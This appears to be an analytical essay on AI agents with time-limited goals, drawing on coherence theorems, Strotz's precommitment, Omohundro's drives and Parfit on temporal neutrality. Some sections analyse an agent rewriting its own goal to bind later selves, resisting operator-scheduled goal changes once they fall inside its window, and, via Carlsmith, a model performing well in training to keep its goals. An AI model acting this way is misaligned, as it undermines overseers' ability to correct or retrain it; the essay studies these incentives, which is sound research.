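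The agent's incentive to change also depends on which slice bears the losses. In the sell-off and the delayed buy-back, the slice that makes the sale profits from it and has no reason to stop. With the fee, the slice that pays would benefit from a cheaper way to bind its successors. So an agent could lose nearly everything to traders while no slice sees anything to correct in its own sales.

### What coherence theorems show about real agents

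AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether results like these tell us anything about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the optimistic reading of the mathematics. In its example, someone whose preferences between cities go in a circle will waste time on taxi rides. Avoiding this kind of self-defeating behaviour requires consistent preferences, but it doesn't determine which city to prefer. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* makes the general claim that if no consistent ordering fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must be following a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

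Rohin Shah objected that this says little about how an agent will behave. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed. According to the comment, this logic holds, but Shah overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah, arguing that coherence arguments still describe a force on agents, even if they don't settle what agents must be like.

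By Shah's argument, someone who only watched the rolling-horizon agent hand over 0.89 a round couldn't prove that it was losing anything, because it might want exactly that history. But we have specified that this agent counts each unit in its window equally, so 4.20 units are worse for it than 30.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the mathematical basis for claims about exploitation. The most often cited theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, is that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, and it doesn't involve exploitation. Money-pump arguments do, but they depend on assumptions that may be false. Thornley points out that philosophers need them to show that rationality requires the axioms, while AI safety researchers need them to show that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms.

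A rolling-horizon agent maximises an expected sum at every step, so it satisfies all four of the theorem's axioms. Traders can still take most of what it has, because its preferences at different times conflict and the axioms only cover preferences at a single time.

Thornley mainly disputes completeness, the axiom that an agent must prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar comes with the egg. An exploiter could try to get this person to trade the egg plus a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. He proves that, under certain assumptions, this policy blocks every money pump of this kind without requiring the agent to act against its preferences.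 One objection in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* is that he would need a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of reaching the same conclusion.

His policy doesn't protect a rolling-horizon agent, because his proof assumes that preferences stay the same. Suppose the agent has sold the unit due at step 31 for 0.01 and can buy it back at step 2 for 0.90. By the agent's weights at step 2, keeping the unit would have been worth 1. Buying it back leaves the agent 0.89 worse off than keeping it would have, and not buying it back leaves it 0.99 worse off, so the policy forbids both options. If the agent uses its step 1 weights instead, the policy requires it to leave the unit sold, but then it has to turn down something it now values at 1 and could buy for 0.90.

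## What an agent would do if it could rewrite its own goal

An agent that expects to abandon its plan later can try to prevent itself from doing so. Strotz called this precommitment and gave everyday examples. He took his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by being paid sooner. Other people join savings clubs that pay poor returns, or enlist in the army. They often regret it later, at least for a while, and Strotz points out that precommitment would have no purpose if they didn't.

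With the growing reward, an agent with N = 2 might first be able to collect at step 2 but expect to wait then. At step 1, it would give up as much as 2/3 to commit itself to collecting at step 2, because it would otherwise get nothing within its step-1 window.

Strotz thought uncertainty explained why people don't precommit more often. They don't know what they will want or what opportunities will come up, so they also value keeping their options open.

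### Choosing what later slices want

A device that forces one action can leave the agent worse off. On 1 December, the server agent with a 30-day window might lock the disk bay for the month to stop its later slices from taking the server down for an hour. If it then learned that the disk would fail on 20 December, the lock would make it lose a day of uptime. Changing what its later slices want avoids this problem, because they could still respond to the news.

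Suppose a slice can write the weights that all later slices will use. It judges the results by its own weights, so it can't do better than to have successors who rank every plan as it does. It therefore gives them its own weights on the remaining steps. For a slice at step k with a rolling horizon, the new weights are

w(t) = 1 for t up to and including k+N−1, and 0 afterwards

This is a fixed-deadline goal with D = k+N−1. The agent keeps its time limit, but the limit stops moving.

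Lattimore and Hutter published the main step of this argument. They note that using the first step's weights at every later step always gives time-consistent weights, and they present this as a method for constructing such weights. The conclusion that a rolling-horizon agent would apply this method to itself is derived from their construction and Strotz's reasoning about precommitment.

The agent must also foresee the conflict to have a reason to rewrite its goal. A naive agent sees no need to, because it already expects to keep to its plan. An agent with N = 1 has no reason to either, because its successors' actions all fall outside its window. A sophisticated agent with a longer window would freeze its goal at once if doing so had no downside, because if it waited a step, its successor would choose a deadline one step later.

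The deadline therefore depends on when the agent gains the ability to rewrite its goal, not on anything about the server or the operator's wishes. If the server agent gains the ability on 1 December, its deadline is 30 December, and it lets the disk fail on 5 January. If it gains the ability on 7 December, its deadline is 5 January, and it replaces the disk.

### After the frozen date

The slice that freezes the goal gives no weight to anything after step k+N−1, so it has no preference about its successors' goals from then on. It might leave them with weights of 0 and therefore no preferences. It might equally well make a temporary edit that expires at the deadline. The rolling horizon would then return at step k+N, and the slice at that step would freeze the goal again. By repeating this, the agent would give itself a reset deadline with periods of N steps.

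The slice would be equally willing to leave its distant successors with an unbounded goal, so a trivial difference in effort could decide the outcome. If a permanent edit takes slightly more work than a temporary one, the agent makes the temporary one.

Freezing the goal can help or harm people who care about the long run. With the growing reward, an agent that freezes its goal at step 1 secures 2/3, when it might otherwise never collect anything. But if an agent with a ten-step window and 100 units to use froze its goal, it would use them all in ten steps instead of leaving about 35 for later.

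### Why an agent might leave its goal alone

Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) seems to point the other way. He expects self-improving systems to represent their goals as utility functions, and he concludes that almost all of them will protect these functions from modification. He calls such tendencies "drives" and says they will appear unless something counteracts them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being changed to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

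If nobody interferes, the chess robot's successors will want to play chess, so a robot that wants its successors to share its current goal has a reason to prevent changes to it. A rolling-horizon agent has the same reason to change its goal, because its successors will want something different from what it wants now if the goal is left alone.

Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) also describes a drive for systems to clarify their goals, for example by deciding how much chess matters relative to checkers. An agent that has both goals at the same time can weigh them against each other. But when the conflict is between time slices of the agent, whichever slice edits the goal can settle the conflict in its own favour.

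Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument for goal preservation into mathematics. In one version of their model, the agent chooses at each step both an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. They compare three ways it might evaluate the future:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Predicts how a change would alter its behaviour | Attitude to changing itself |
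|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | not necessarily | in favour |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | no | indifferent |
| Realistic | its current utility function | yes | against harmful changes |

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface, which lets it set its utility to the maximum whatever happens. A hedonistic program uses the bug and then has no reason to win. An ignorant one might use it by accident. A realistic one doesn't use it, because its later self would then play worse chess. They prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original utility function. In 2012, Bill Hibbard had shown only that an optimal agent could leave itself unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents.

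The proof assumes geometric discounting, so the agent's preferences are consistent over time from the start. It also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that neither its utility nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on the modifications. The result covers only situations that the agent reaches. It doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program to get rewards without winning.

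A rolling horizon breaks the assumption about discounting, and the same reasoning now favours rewriting the goal. If a realistic agent leaves its goal unchanged at step 1, its successor will act on a window that has moved. By the weights at step 1, a successor with a fixed deadline of step N is at least as good in every situation and better in some. The agent therefore adopts that fixed deadline and has no reason to change its goal again before step N.

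Everitt and colleagues mention a close parallel in proposals for agents whose utility function changes as they learn what people value. A realistic agent of this kind would want to modify itself to stop learning, because it judges the later function by its current one. A rolling horizon also changes over time, but on a schedule rather than in response to evidence.

Their model lets the agent make any modification at any time. This assumption doesn't weaken a proof that the agent won't misuse its power, since a less capable agent has fewer opportunities to misuse it. But the freeze depends on the agent's abilities, because the agent has to find whatever sets its window and change that without damaging anything else.

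How an agent evaluates changes to its goal matters as much as its window. If rewards are never negative, a hedonistic agent that can alter only N would make N as large as possible, because adding steps never lowers the sum of rewards. A realistic agent with the same window would freeze that window.

### A compromise among all the slices

An agent that freezes its goal lets its values at one time decide for all other times. Pettigrew (2018) asks in *Choosing for Changing Selves* how people should decide when they expect their values to change, sometimes because of the decision itself. He was long unsure whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adoption. He proposes treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves and choosing by a weighted average of those selves' values.

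In 1955, John Harsanyi gave a standard argument for weighted sums that applies to groups of people. Suppose each member of a group, and the group as a whole, satisfies the axioms of expected utility. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, and that it prefers one option whenever some members prefer it and none prefer the other. Then the group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with a positive weight for each member.

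Treating an agent's slices as the members gives a simple result, which follows from the weights of a rolling horizon and doesn't come from Pettigrew or Harsanyi. With N = 3 and an equal vote for each slice, the weights are:

| Slice | Weights on steps 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Step 2 | –, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Step 3 | –, –, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Step 4 | –, –, –, 1, 1, 1 |
| Step 5 | –, –, –, –, 1, 1 |
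| Step 6 | –, –, –, –, –, 1 |
| Total | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

Step t lies inside the windows of the slices from t−N+1 to t. When t is less than N, only t of these slices exist, so the total weight on step t is min(t, N). This weight never falls to zero, so the compromise is an unbounded goal. It is also time-consistent, because the weight on each step stays the same as time passes.

The votes can be unequal. Each step lies inside the window of the slice at that step, so any sum that gives every slice a positive weight also gives every step some weight. The freeze is the extreme case in which one slice has all the votes.

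The result depends on the agent having no last step. If it runs for ten steps and N = 3, the total weight on each step reaches 3 at step 3, stays there through step 10, then falls to 2 at step 11, 1 at step 12 and 0 after that. A fixed deadline stays in place under any compromise of this kind, because no slice gives weight to steps after it.

The compromise has to keep counting past slices to stay consistent over time. Suppose the agent instead works out a new compromise at every step and leaves past slices out. With N = 3, its weights are then always 1, 2, 3, 3 and so on, counted from the present. At step 1, it prefers 1.7 units at step 2 to 1 unit at step 3, because 1.7 × 2 is more than 1 × 3. At step 2, it prefers the 1 unit at step 3, because 1.7 × 1 is less than 1 × 2. This reversal makes the compromise time-inconsistent. Pettigrew avoids this particular problem by including past selves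 in his average.

Compromise also brings back the difficulties of unbounded goals. With N = 2, collecting the growing reward is worth 1/2 at step 1, 4/3 at step 2 and 3/2 at step 3, and the value keeps rising, so the agent never collects. If each slice instead gets 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the agent collects a reward of 3/4 at step 3. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so someone has to choose the 0.9.

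### Who could carry out the compromise

Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers. Each year the oldest brother decides how to divide the income from an estate, and then he dies. While he is in charge, he can set up a trust that nobody can revoke, or favour the brothers he likes best. A slice that can rewrite its successors' goals has the same power over them.

Judged by its weights at step 1, an agent can't do better than to freeze its goal at that step. Suppose an agent with a three-step window can have either 1 unit at step 3 or 5 units at step 4. If it freezes its goal at step 1, it takes the 1 unit. The compromise gives both steps a weight of 3, so the agent takes the 5 units, which are worth nothing by its step 1 weights. It would also take the 5 units if it left its goal alone, so by those weights the compromise gains it nothing in this case.

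The slice may gain from a compromise in other cases, since a compromise would protect a naive agent from the trader who buys units cheaply and sells them back a step later. But freezing the goal would be slightly better for the slice, because the agent would still sell the units due after its deadline and would never buy them back.

Later slices can't bargain with earlier ones for better terms, because they can't reward or punish a slice that has already passed. Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self-Control*, presents such bargaining as a source of self-control for people who can't precommit. An agent that can rewrite its goal can precommit, so it needs bargaining less.

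Someone outside the agent could impose the compromise or pay for it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced agent might change its own utility function to help it bargain, make promises or resist blackmail. For this to work, others would have to be able to observe at least part of the function. Self-Aware Systems treats such cases as rare, and gives the example of a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products.

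A time-limited agent would accept some changes to its goal in return for very little, whether or not it is poor. An operator could offer it 0.01 now to adopt an unbounded goal from the first step after its window. The agent would accept, since it gives no weight to steps after the window. But it would still pursue its old goal until then, so it might use up all 100 units before the unbounded goal takes effect.

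Strotz thought upbringing changes people's weights in a similar way. He supposed that most people at first overvalue the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to discount at a constant rate. He considered setting this rate to how fast their weights fall at the present moment, but asked why that would be the right one. In a rolling horizon of more than one step, the weights don't fall at first, so his rule would set the discount rate to zero and the agent would count every date in the planning period equally.

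He was also willing to let people bind themselves if the arrangement started a couple of years later. He thought a person is as good a judge as anyone of how much 1960 should count relative to 1970. This reasoning doesn't apply to the server agent, which gives no weight to either year and so has no preference about how to divide anything between them.

### Resisting changes from outside

An agent has a reason to resist a change to its goal only if the change would make things worse by its present weights. The date on which the change takes effect therefore matters as much as its content. Applying this rule to the five forms gives:

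| Goal | Changes it may have reason to resist | Change it would make itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | those that take effect by step D | none |
| Rolling horizon, N of at least 2 | those that take effect within its window | freeze the window |
| Reset deadline | those that take effect in the current period | none |
| Geometric | those at any date, though later ones matter less | none |
| Unbounded | those at any date | none |

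Suppose an agent has a deadline of step 100 and each reward is at most 1. The agent can lose at most 10 units of reward from a change at step 91, and nothing from a change at step 101. But it has no reason to help with the later change, and it would still object if preparations for that change interrupted its work before the deadline.

A rolling-horizon agent may start to resist the change as it gets closer. If N = 30 and an operator schedules a change for step 100, the slices up to step 70 have no reason to resist it. The slice at step 71 is the first whose window includes step 100, so it may try to cancel the change. An operator who makes the change irrevocable by step 70 avoids this conflict. The agent also has less reason to resist than an agent with a fixed deadline, because its successors would depart from its present goal anyway. It resists only if the operator's change would serve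 its current window worse than those successors would.

A reset deadline is time-inconsistent, but it gives the agent no reason to rewrite its goal. The goal's weights change only when a period ends, and by then every step that the agent's earlier slices cared about has passed. Those slices don't care what their successors do in the next period, so they gain nothing by stopping the reset. An agent wants to rewrite its goal only if its successors will disagree with it about steps it already cares about.

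A fixed-deadline agent's goal is also easier to protect, because the protection has to last only until the deadline. *ACI 4 Seed AI Is the New Perpetual Motion Machine*, a forum post that replies to Omohundro, objects that no method of preserving an agent's values is perfect, so no agent can preserve them for as long as it wants. If the protection has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing at each step, it has about a 97 per cent chance of lasting 30 steps, but less than a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting 10,000.

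Carlsmith describes how an AI model with a goal that extends beyond the episode might protect that goal during training. The model would perform well so that training is less likely to change its goals, and it would expect those goals to have power later. Carlsmith also quotes a 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues, which requires the model's objective to extend across parameter updates, the adjustments that training makes to the model.

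If a model's goal covers only the time before its next update, that goal gives it no reason to avoid being changed by the update, whether the deadline is fixed or resets. A model with a rolling horizon has no reason to resist the update while the update is outside its window, but may have one once the update falls inside. If the model could edit its own goal at that point, freezing the window would give it a fixed deadline after the update and a stable goal to protect until then.

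## Whether reflection gives a reason to drop a time limit

An agent might also change its goal because it decides that the time limit is unjustified. On 1 December, the server agent could ask why an outage on 30 December matters and one on 31 December doesn't, even if no trader is exploiting the agent. Philosophers since Plato have asked similar questions about people, mostly how much someone should care about different parts of their own future.

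### Consistency and temporal neutrality

*‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* describes someone who would take one cookie now rather than wait for more, but who doesn't mind an extra day's delay when the wait is already a week long. This person is likely to change their mind as the week runs out, which violates time consistency. Time neutralists think that choosing the one cookie because it comes earlier is irrational even before any change of mind, since the reason is arbitrary and acting on it lowers the pleasure the person can expect overall.

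Temporal neutrality is the view that the time at which something happens does not by itself affect how much it matters. *No tears for spilt milk* gives the philosopher David Brink's definition, under which a neutral agent doesn't prefer one event to another solely because of when it happens, and treats all parts of life as equally significant. For a goal that adds up outcomes, this means giving every step the same weight.

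| Goal | Time-consistent | Temporally neutral | What the weight depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | yes | no | the date |
| Rolling horizon | no | no | distance from now |
| Reset deadline | no | no | the date and the current period |
| Geometric | yes | no | distance from now |
| Unbounded, equal weights | yes | yes | neither |

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem shows that fixed-deadline goals stay consistent over time, so an agent that has such a goal and cares only about consistency has nothing to correct. If reflection does give a fixed-deadline agent a reason to drop its deadline, that reason must come from temporal neutrality or a similar principle.

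### The case for neutrality

*Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* quotes John Rawls, who agreed with Henry Sidgwick that rationality implies an impartial concern for all parts of our life. Rawls thought a mere difference in time was no reason to care more or less about something, though a nearer advantage could count for more if it was more certain.

Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, compares times with people. We often judge a policy by how it distributes goods and harms among people, and we can also judge it by how it distributes them over time. If it seems wrong to count one person's welfare for less than another's without a reason, it may seem just as wrong to count one year of a person's life for less than another year without a reason.

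Meghan Sullivan's 2018 book *Time Biases* relies largely on two principles, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Under the Success Principle, a rational agent always prefers that the rest of her life go as well as possible. Under the Non-Arbitrariness Principle, a prudentially rational agent's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences.

According to the argument from success, someone with a bias towards the near sometimes takes a small good now over a greater one later. Her life from then on goes worse than it could have, so she violates the principle. This assumes a measure of how well a life goes that counts its near and distant parts equally. That assumption is widely shared for a person's own interests. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, says that every plausible theory of self-interest discounts for uncertainty but not for mere remoteness. But there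 is no such agreement about how to measure how well things go for a server. A fixed-deadline agent told to make things go as well as possible could reply that it already does, since it measures success by uptime before the deadline.

In *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, Latham et al. distinguish arguments that a preference is arbitrary from "upshot" arguments that it can make the agent worse off. Upshot arguments don't always support neutrality about time. An agent that counts all steps equally never collects the growing reward, while one with a deadline of step 5 collects 5/6.

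The argument from arbitrariness requires only the premise that a date, or a distance from now, is an arbitrary difference, so it doesn't need a measure of success. Most of the disagreement is about that premise.

The premise also has consequences that many people dislike. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unsure which of two patients he is. One had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday and has forgotten it. The other will have one hour of it later today. Parfit would much rather be the first patient, and he thinks most of us would too, even though that life contains nine more hours of pain. Philosophers have tended to condemn the bias towards the near but accept this bias towards the future. Greene and Sullivan (2015), in *Against Time Bias*, argue that this combination is untenable and that anyone who rejects the bias towards the near should be completely neutral about time.

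### Tuesdays, the next year and the next mile

Parfit's best-known example of an arbitrary concern is a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, who cares equally about his whole future except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the agony will be his and that "Tuesday" is just a name in a conventional calendar. Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain.

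The man minds pain as much as anyone once Tuesday comes, so his indifference only looks like a limit by date. The weight he gives a particular Tuesday jumps from 0 to 1 when the day arrives, and he will then want to cancel the operation he chose on Monday. Under a pure limit by date, he wouldn't mind his agony even while he was feeling it, and it is doubtful that this would still be agony. An agent can, however, be indifferent to a January outage even when January comes. A fixed deadline can therefore be consistent for uptime, but could hardly be so for the agent's own pain.

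The closest case to a limit by distance is a man who cares equally about the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, because the three weeks count as only one and a half. Two months later, both periods fall within the year, so the three weeks count in full and by his weights he should prefer the two. Someone with a one-year rolling horizon would show the same reversal in a more extreme form, because he would prefer any amount of pain beyond the year to a pinprick within it.

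Parfit contrasts this man with people whose concern fades gradually. He thinks caring less about a pain because it is further away is perhaps defensible, but he can't see how a pain 53 weeks away could matter half as much as one 52 weeks away. If so, geometric discounting is easier to defend than a rolling horizon, even though both depend on distance. He was less lenient later, in *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995). There he says that the fact that an ordeal would be further in the future is no reason at all to postpone it if it will get worse. He adds that our bias towards the near differs from indifference to Tuesdays mainly in being less obviously arbitrary.

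Both men are choosing among their own pains, whereas Parfit's Within-a-Mile-Altruist cares about other people. He gives generously after a fire or flood that affects people within a mile of his home, but gives nothing if they live a mile and a quarter away. Parfit specifies that the man really does care less about the more distant victims, and isn't just following a policy to limit how much he gives. This distinction matters for deadlines because an operator whose contract ends on 31 December has a reason to stop then, while an agent that stops caring on that date without any such reason is more like the altruist.

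### Reasons that hold only now

Parfit's alternative to all this is the present-aim theory, according to which what people have most reason to do depends on what they want or value when they act. He describes three versions. In the instrumental version, any desire counts. In the deliberative version, what counts is what people would want if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. Parfit favours the critical version, which adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and that others may be rationally required.

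Under the instrumental version, the server agent has no reason to drop either kind of limit. Under the deliberative version, this is true only if the agent would keep the limit after thinking clearly, and Parfit suggests a way to test that. A volunteer imagines a pain and a pleasure as vividly as possible before learning when each will happen. The volunteer also knows that a pill will erase the memory of the decision, so there will be no dread or anticipation. If learning the dates changes the volunteer's choice, the reason can't be a failure to imagine the distant future vividly. The fixed-deadline agent would change its choice in the same way, preferring an hour's outage to a day's until it learned that only the hour fell before the deadline. More facts or better foresight wouldn't remove its limit.

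For the remaining, critical version, Parfit imagines a man called Proximus who defends the bias towards the near. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and often postpones a pain even though this makes it worse. The best argument against him is that a pain is no less painful for being further in the future. Proximus replies that a pain is also no less painful for being someone else's. He asks why he may not consider when he feels a pain if self-interested people may consider who feels it.

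The server agent isn't self-interested, but it could make a similar reply. An outage on another company's server lasts just as long and may do just as much harm. If the agent is allowed to care about only one server, it seems odd to insist that it care about every month. An agent that dropped its time limit because a later outage is just as bad would have the same reason to start caring about other servers.

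Sidgwick had noticed this parallel. If an egoist may ask why he should sacrifice his happiness for someone else's, he wrote, then we must also be allowed to ask why anyone should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later. Parfit develops this into his Appeal to Full Relativity. People deciding what to do ask "What shall I do now?", and Parfit argues that "I" and "now" should get the same treatment. If something can be a reason for one person and not for others, it can also be a reason at one time and not at others. He objects to the theory that we should always do what is best for ourselves over our whole lives, because it favours one person but no particular time.

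One objection is that every later time will eventually be "now" for me, whereas other people will never be "me". Parfit allows that this has some force. It also distinguishes a rolling horizon from a fixed deadline. The server agent with a rolling horizon will one day care about 5 January, so it is ignoring the concerns of a later self. With a fixed deadline of 31 December, no later self will ever care about 5 January.

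An argument from Thomas Nagel, which Parfit discusses, further distinguishes rolling horizons from fixed deadlines. In Nagel's early view, if I will have a reason to promote something, I have a reason to promote it now. An agent with a rolling horizon will have a reason to care about each future step when it arrives, because the step will then be inside the window. By Nagel's principle, the agent already has a reason to care about all of those steps, so its goal becomes unbounded. The principle doesn't change a fixed-deadline goal, because the agent will never have a reason of its own to care about a step after the deadline.

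Parfit rejects Nagel's principle. From the age of 7 to 24, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later stopped wanting it. He did lose the desire, without coming to think poetry less worthwhile, and he finds it hard to believe that he still has a strong reason to write poems. If we can lose a reason when we lose the desire it depends on, he argues, it is harder to insist that we must already have the reason before we have the desire.

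Nagel also objected that a theory based on present desires could give people reason to set traps for their future selves. A rolling-horizon agent does something like this when it freezes its goal. Parfit answers that the theory still succeeds at each time by the standard of that time, just as a theory of self-interest can succeed for each person while making a whole group worse off. He grants that both objections have some force, but he thinks they support a morality that is neutral between people as well as times, so they can't justify neutrality about time alone.

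### Judging each slice by itself

Time-slice rationality, the view used earlier to defend the rolling-horizon agent against the charge that its losses to traders were irrational, also challenges the demand for consistency. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, identifies two central claims in Hedden's book on the subject. The first is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. The second, Impartiality, concerns how beliefs about one's attitudes at other times bear on what one ought to think or do now. For this purpose, Hedden treats one's past and future time-slices much like other people and gives them no special authority.

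If Hedden is right, the time-slices on 1 December and 7 December can disagree about the disk without either being irrational. DiGiovanni uses this view in *Against dynamic consistency* to support his doubts that rationality requires consistency over time.

One reply is that people couldn't plan without some rule that connects different times. Someone may decide to go on holiday in August and leave the details for later. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes at least one such rule, a norm to fill in the details of partial plans. The server agent could follow this norm and keep its rolling horizon, because the norm doesn't govern what the agent cares about. After deciding on 7 December to replace the disk before 5 January, for example, the agent would still have to choose a day.

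Hedden's view doesn't protect either limit from the charge of arbitrariness, because that charge can be made against what the agent wants at a single moment. If it is irrational on 1 December to care about 30 December and not 31 December, it is irrational whatever the agent wants on other days. Time-slice rationality therefore weakens the demand for consistency, which only the rolling horizon fails to meet, but not the demand for neutrality, which both limits fail to meet.

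### Arguments for fading concern

Some philosophers argue that it is reasonable to care less about the distant future because less of one's present self will be there to experience it. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers this roughly the best justification of discounting, but argues that the standard version can justify only a form of discounting that traders could exploit. The standard version gives people two reasons to care about a future self. The first is psychological connectedness, which consists of direct links such as memories and intentions and tends to fade. The second is psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of such links and can last a whole life.

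Combining continuity and connectedness can make a person's preferences reverse over time. Suppose continuity contributes a constant 1/2 to the weight on each future day, and connectedness contributes another 1/2 that halves every day. The weights are then 1, 0.75, 0.625 and so on. Someone with these weights can have 0.8 units of reward on one day or 1 unit the day after. A day before the first reward, they prefer the 1 unit, by 0.625 to 0.6. When the day of the first reward arrives, they prefer the 0.8 units, by 0.8 to 0.75. Connectedness alone, fading at a constant rate, would give geometric discounting and no reversal.

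Neither form supports a cut-off, because a cut-off would require the connection to stay intact for N steps and then vanish all at once. Even then, the argument would only explain why an agent cared less about its own later experiences, not why the server's uptime should matter less.

In *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, Callender (2023) argues from neutrality to geometric discounting, which economists usually call exponential. He derives stationarity, the condition that delaying two options equally doesn't change their ranking, from two premises suggested by temporal neutralism. Someone can be neutral about where a pair of options falls on the calendar and still give later steps less weight, as geometric discounting does, because they think each day's delay makes an option less valuable. But a strict neutralist thinks delay by itself doesn't reduce an option's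 value.

Callender's weaker kind of neutrality would still exclude both limits, because a goal with a cut-off can't be stationary. So an agent could accept that delay matters and still conclude that it must drop its cut-off. Whether rationality requires stationarity is disputed, and Callender has argued elsewhere that non-stationary discounting is often rational.

### One desire or a new one every day

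On 1 December, the server agent with the 30-day window wants uptime until 30 December. On 7 December, it wants uptime until 5 January. It has followed the same rule throughout, so it isn't obvious whether it has changed its mind.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry describes a professor who wants to be on time for a meeting at noon. He knows that the meeting starts at noon, but he gets up from his desk only when he realises that it starts now. His new belief can't be restated as one about noon unless he also believes that it is noon now. David Lewis, in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), proposes that such beliefs are about oneself and not just about what the world is like. The professor who believes that the meeting starts now ascribes to himself the property of being at a time when it starts. Lewis applies the same idea to desires, and holds that, strictly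 speaking, it is a time-slice of a person that has them.

A time-relative desire specifies its object by distance from now rather than by date. In Lewis's terms, every time slice of the rolling-horizon agent wants to have the same property, that of being at the start of 30 days of uptime. Each slice is at a different time, so the dates on which the agent wants uptime change daily. The fixed-deadline agent's desire doesn't refer to "now", so both the property it wants to have and the dates on which it wants uptime stay the same.

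The rolling-horizon agent has one lasting desire if we count by the property it wants, but a new desire every day if we count by the dated events that would satisfy it. Counting by the property explains why the agent doesn't experience a change of values and could describe its goal in the same words all year. But wanting the same property doesn't make two parties agree. Two runners in a race both want to win, and at most one of them can. The dated events are what matter for predicting what the agent will do about the disk, and the slices of 1 and 7 December disagree about those events.

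On reflection, the agent could therefore restate its desire in either of two ways. It might decide that it wants the next 30 days to go well, whatever the day. As an aim for the world, this becomes "at every step, the next 30 days go well", which covers every future date and has no limit. Or it might decide that its aim is what it wants today, uptime until 30 December, which is a fixed deadline. Both restatements remove the word "now", and neither is equivalent to the original desire. The desire itself doesn't determine which is right, so an agent that felt obliged to restate it would need some further reason to choose.

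The agent could also refuse to restate its goal. Perry's example of a professor who sets off for a meeting only when he realizes that it starts now shows that agents need beliefs about what time it is now, so referring to the present doesn't by itself make a goal suspect. But Parfit was inclined to think that "now" is no more objective than "I" or "here", and that the passage of time is a myth. In an interview, he uses this view to support caring equally about past and future experiences. An agent persuaded by it might decide that its goals shouldn't depend on when "now" is, but that would give it no reason to move a fixed deadline.

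### From one's own welfare to goals about the world

Most arguments for neutrality are about a person's own welfare. Caring equally about all parts of one's life means giving every day weight 1 until death, after which there is no more life to count. This amounts to a fixed deadline of unknown date, and few people would call it arbitrary. A goal about the world usually has no such end. The server's users, for example, will still need it in January, whether or not the agent is running.

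A goal can extend beyond the life of the person who holds it. Parfit, for example, wanted Venice never to be destroyed, even after his death, so his desire couldn't depend on his still having it then. If someone who had given money to protect Venice said that floods mattered only until 2050, we would ask what was special about that year.

Sometimes a deadline marks a real difference in what happens. Parfit imagines that he has parted in anger from a friend who is now dying abroad, and has sent a letter asking her to forgive him. A week later, he doesn't know whether she is still alive or has received it. He wants the letter to arrive before she dies, and he doesn't mind whether both events are in the past or the future. Her death sets the deadline. A letter that arrives a day later is worth nothing to him, because she can't read it.

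A fixed deadline can be defended in this way when outcomes before and after the date differ in more than their timing. If the server runs a sale that ends on 31 December, uptime in January may not be the same kind of good, and a neutral agent could ignore it. Neutrality forbids giving outcomes different weights only when they are alike except for their dates.

The agent might also want uptime until 31 December for no reason. Parfit quotes Nagel's example of a whim, wanting there to be parsley on the moon, and sees nothing irrational in it. A whim could presumably include a date. But the date is harder to explain as a whim if the agent wants uptime for the users' sake, because whatever makes an outage bad for them in December probably makes it bad in January too.

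A rolling horizon is harder to defend by pointing to a difference in the outcome. The agent ignores the 5 January outage on 6 December and starts to care about it on 7 December, but the outage's length, cause and victims are the same on both days. Only the agent's position in time has changed. The best precedent for such a limit is a duty that comes with a role. Parfit notes that doctors have special obligations to their current patients, and not to former patients who have moved to another doctor. A manager who is always responsible for the next 30 days would have a similar duty. However, this defends the limit as part of a job, and someone with that job can still care about what happens on day 31.

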